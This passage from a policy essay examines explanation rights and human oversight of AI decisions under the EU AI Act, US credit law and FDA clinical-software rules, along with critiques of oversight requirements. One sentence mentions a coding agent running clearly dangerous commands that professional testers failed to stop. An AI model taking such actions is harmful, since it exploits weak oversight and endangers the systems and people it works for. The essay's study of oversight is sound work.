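Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR already provides a right to explanation, so AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may be limited. It should matter most when a person makes the decision with help from an AI, a situation GDPR Article 22 often doesn't cover. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants the Court's reading of "meaningful" to apply to Article 86 as well, and asks for guidelines linking the right to an explanation with the right to complain. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give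 reasons when they refuse one.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons, or that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. It must give the principal reasons it actually used, so a lender that gives a plausible reason that played no part in the decision breaks the rule. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty. The Bureau has since withdrawn dozens of guidance documents, but this duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

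These notices can be short. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The rule assumes that lenders can identify the main reasons, which is harder with machine learning because different explanation methods can rank the same applicant's facts differently.

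### Clinical software in the United States

American law on clinical software addresses reliance most directly. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review it before sale. To qualify, the software must work with medical information, but not analyse medical images or signals, and must support recommendations to health professionals. It must also let them independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

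The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's logic, data and validation, along with missing or unusual information about the patient. Software for urgent decisions generally fails the requirement that clinicians be able to review the basis for its recommendations, because they don't have time. Under the January 2026 revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

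The exemption rests on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation will do so, and will notice when the recommendation is wrong. Developers don't have to show that this happens. The heatmap experiments are only indirect evidence, since software that reads X-rays can't qualify for the exemption. The prescribing study by Khanna and colleagues is closer, because its advice was text about medicines. Students in that study did worse on cases the AI got wrong when it gave written reasons or suggested only one medicine. This is a reason for caution about single recommendations, especially since a program that is wrong may also be wrong that only one option is suitable.

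But the basis of a recommendation can include evidence that a doctor can check, not just a persuasive paragraph. For example, if a program recommends a lower dose because of a patient's kidney function and links to the dosing guideline, the doctor can check the laboratory result and the guideline.

### Contesting and auditing decisions

An explanation that doesn't help the loan officer judge a recommendation can still help the applicant contest it. Suppose the program recommends refusal because of an unpaid debt of €3,000, but the applicant paid it off last year. The officer finds the reason sensible and accepts the refusal. In an experiment, the explanation would seem to have increased overreliance. The applicant, who knows the debt is gone, can use the same explanation to get the refusal overturned.

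The difference is that people who contest a decision about themselves often have private information about the case, whereas participants in most experiments had none. For the same reason, the pooled result showing no gain in accuracy from counterfactuals is not an argument against the Court's suggestion. To test an explanation meant for applicants, researchers would have to measure whether wrongly refused applicants find the error, complain and get the decision changed. An explanation may fail that test too, if it is vague or nobody reads it.

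An auditor also has the advantage of seeing many cases. An officer who sees "postcode" among the reasons for one refusal can't tell whether the program discriminates, but an auditor who finds that postcode was a main reason in 30% of refusals in one district and 5% elsewhere knows where to investigate. The omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office, which supervises certain systems, demand access to those systems and explanations of them, and fine companies that supply misleading information.

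Experiments on faithfulness matter more for these purposes than experiments on reliance. An applicant who receives a false reason for a loan refusal may spend months paying off a debt that did not affect the decision. An auditor who sees only a lender's charts may miss a factor that the lender has hidden.

Experiments on how people rely on AI cannot refute the claim that fairness requires giving people reasons for decisions about them. But that claim does not justify telling loan officers that explanations will help them catch errors.

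### Objections to relying on human overseers

The best-known case against oversight rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a human overseer makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. He proposed that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case before approving the system.

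Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object to the awareness requirement in Article 14. The requirement falls mainly on providers, although automation bias also depends on the setting in which people work. For example, a provider can put a warning in the training material, but the hospital decides whether a radiologist has two minutes or ten for each scan. A duty to make someone aware is also hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly, and propose that harmonised standards refer to the research on it and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

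Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it does not prescribe explanations or any other display. It requires that systems allow effective oversight, with measures that suit the risk, so a provider whose heatmaps don't help anyone has not clearly complied. The Act also has separate requirements for risk management, data quality and accuracy, and oversight is meant particularly for the risks that remain after these. Someone also needs the authority to reverse a decision when an applicant proves that the debt was paid, even if the overseer didn't spot the mistake.

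The defence is convincing about the power to override and stop a system but weaker on finding errors, given how many clearly dangerous commands professional testers let a coding agent run. The word "effective" will also mean little unless someone measures whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that checklists are cheap but may not show this, while experiments are expensive and their results may not carry over to other settings.

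A standard could require institutions to test how well their staff judge a system's recommendations. A bank, for example, might take 20 applications where the system's recommendation is known to be wrong, mix them into 200 ordinary-looking files, and record how many errors its officers catch and how many sound recommendations they reject. If they caught only three of the errors, the bank would have to change its review procedure, even if the officers said they understood the system.
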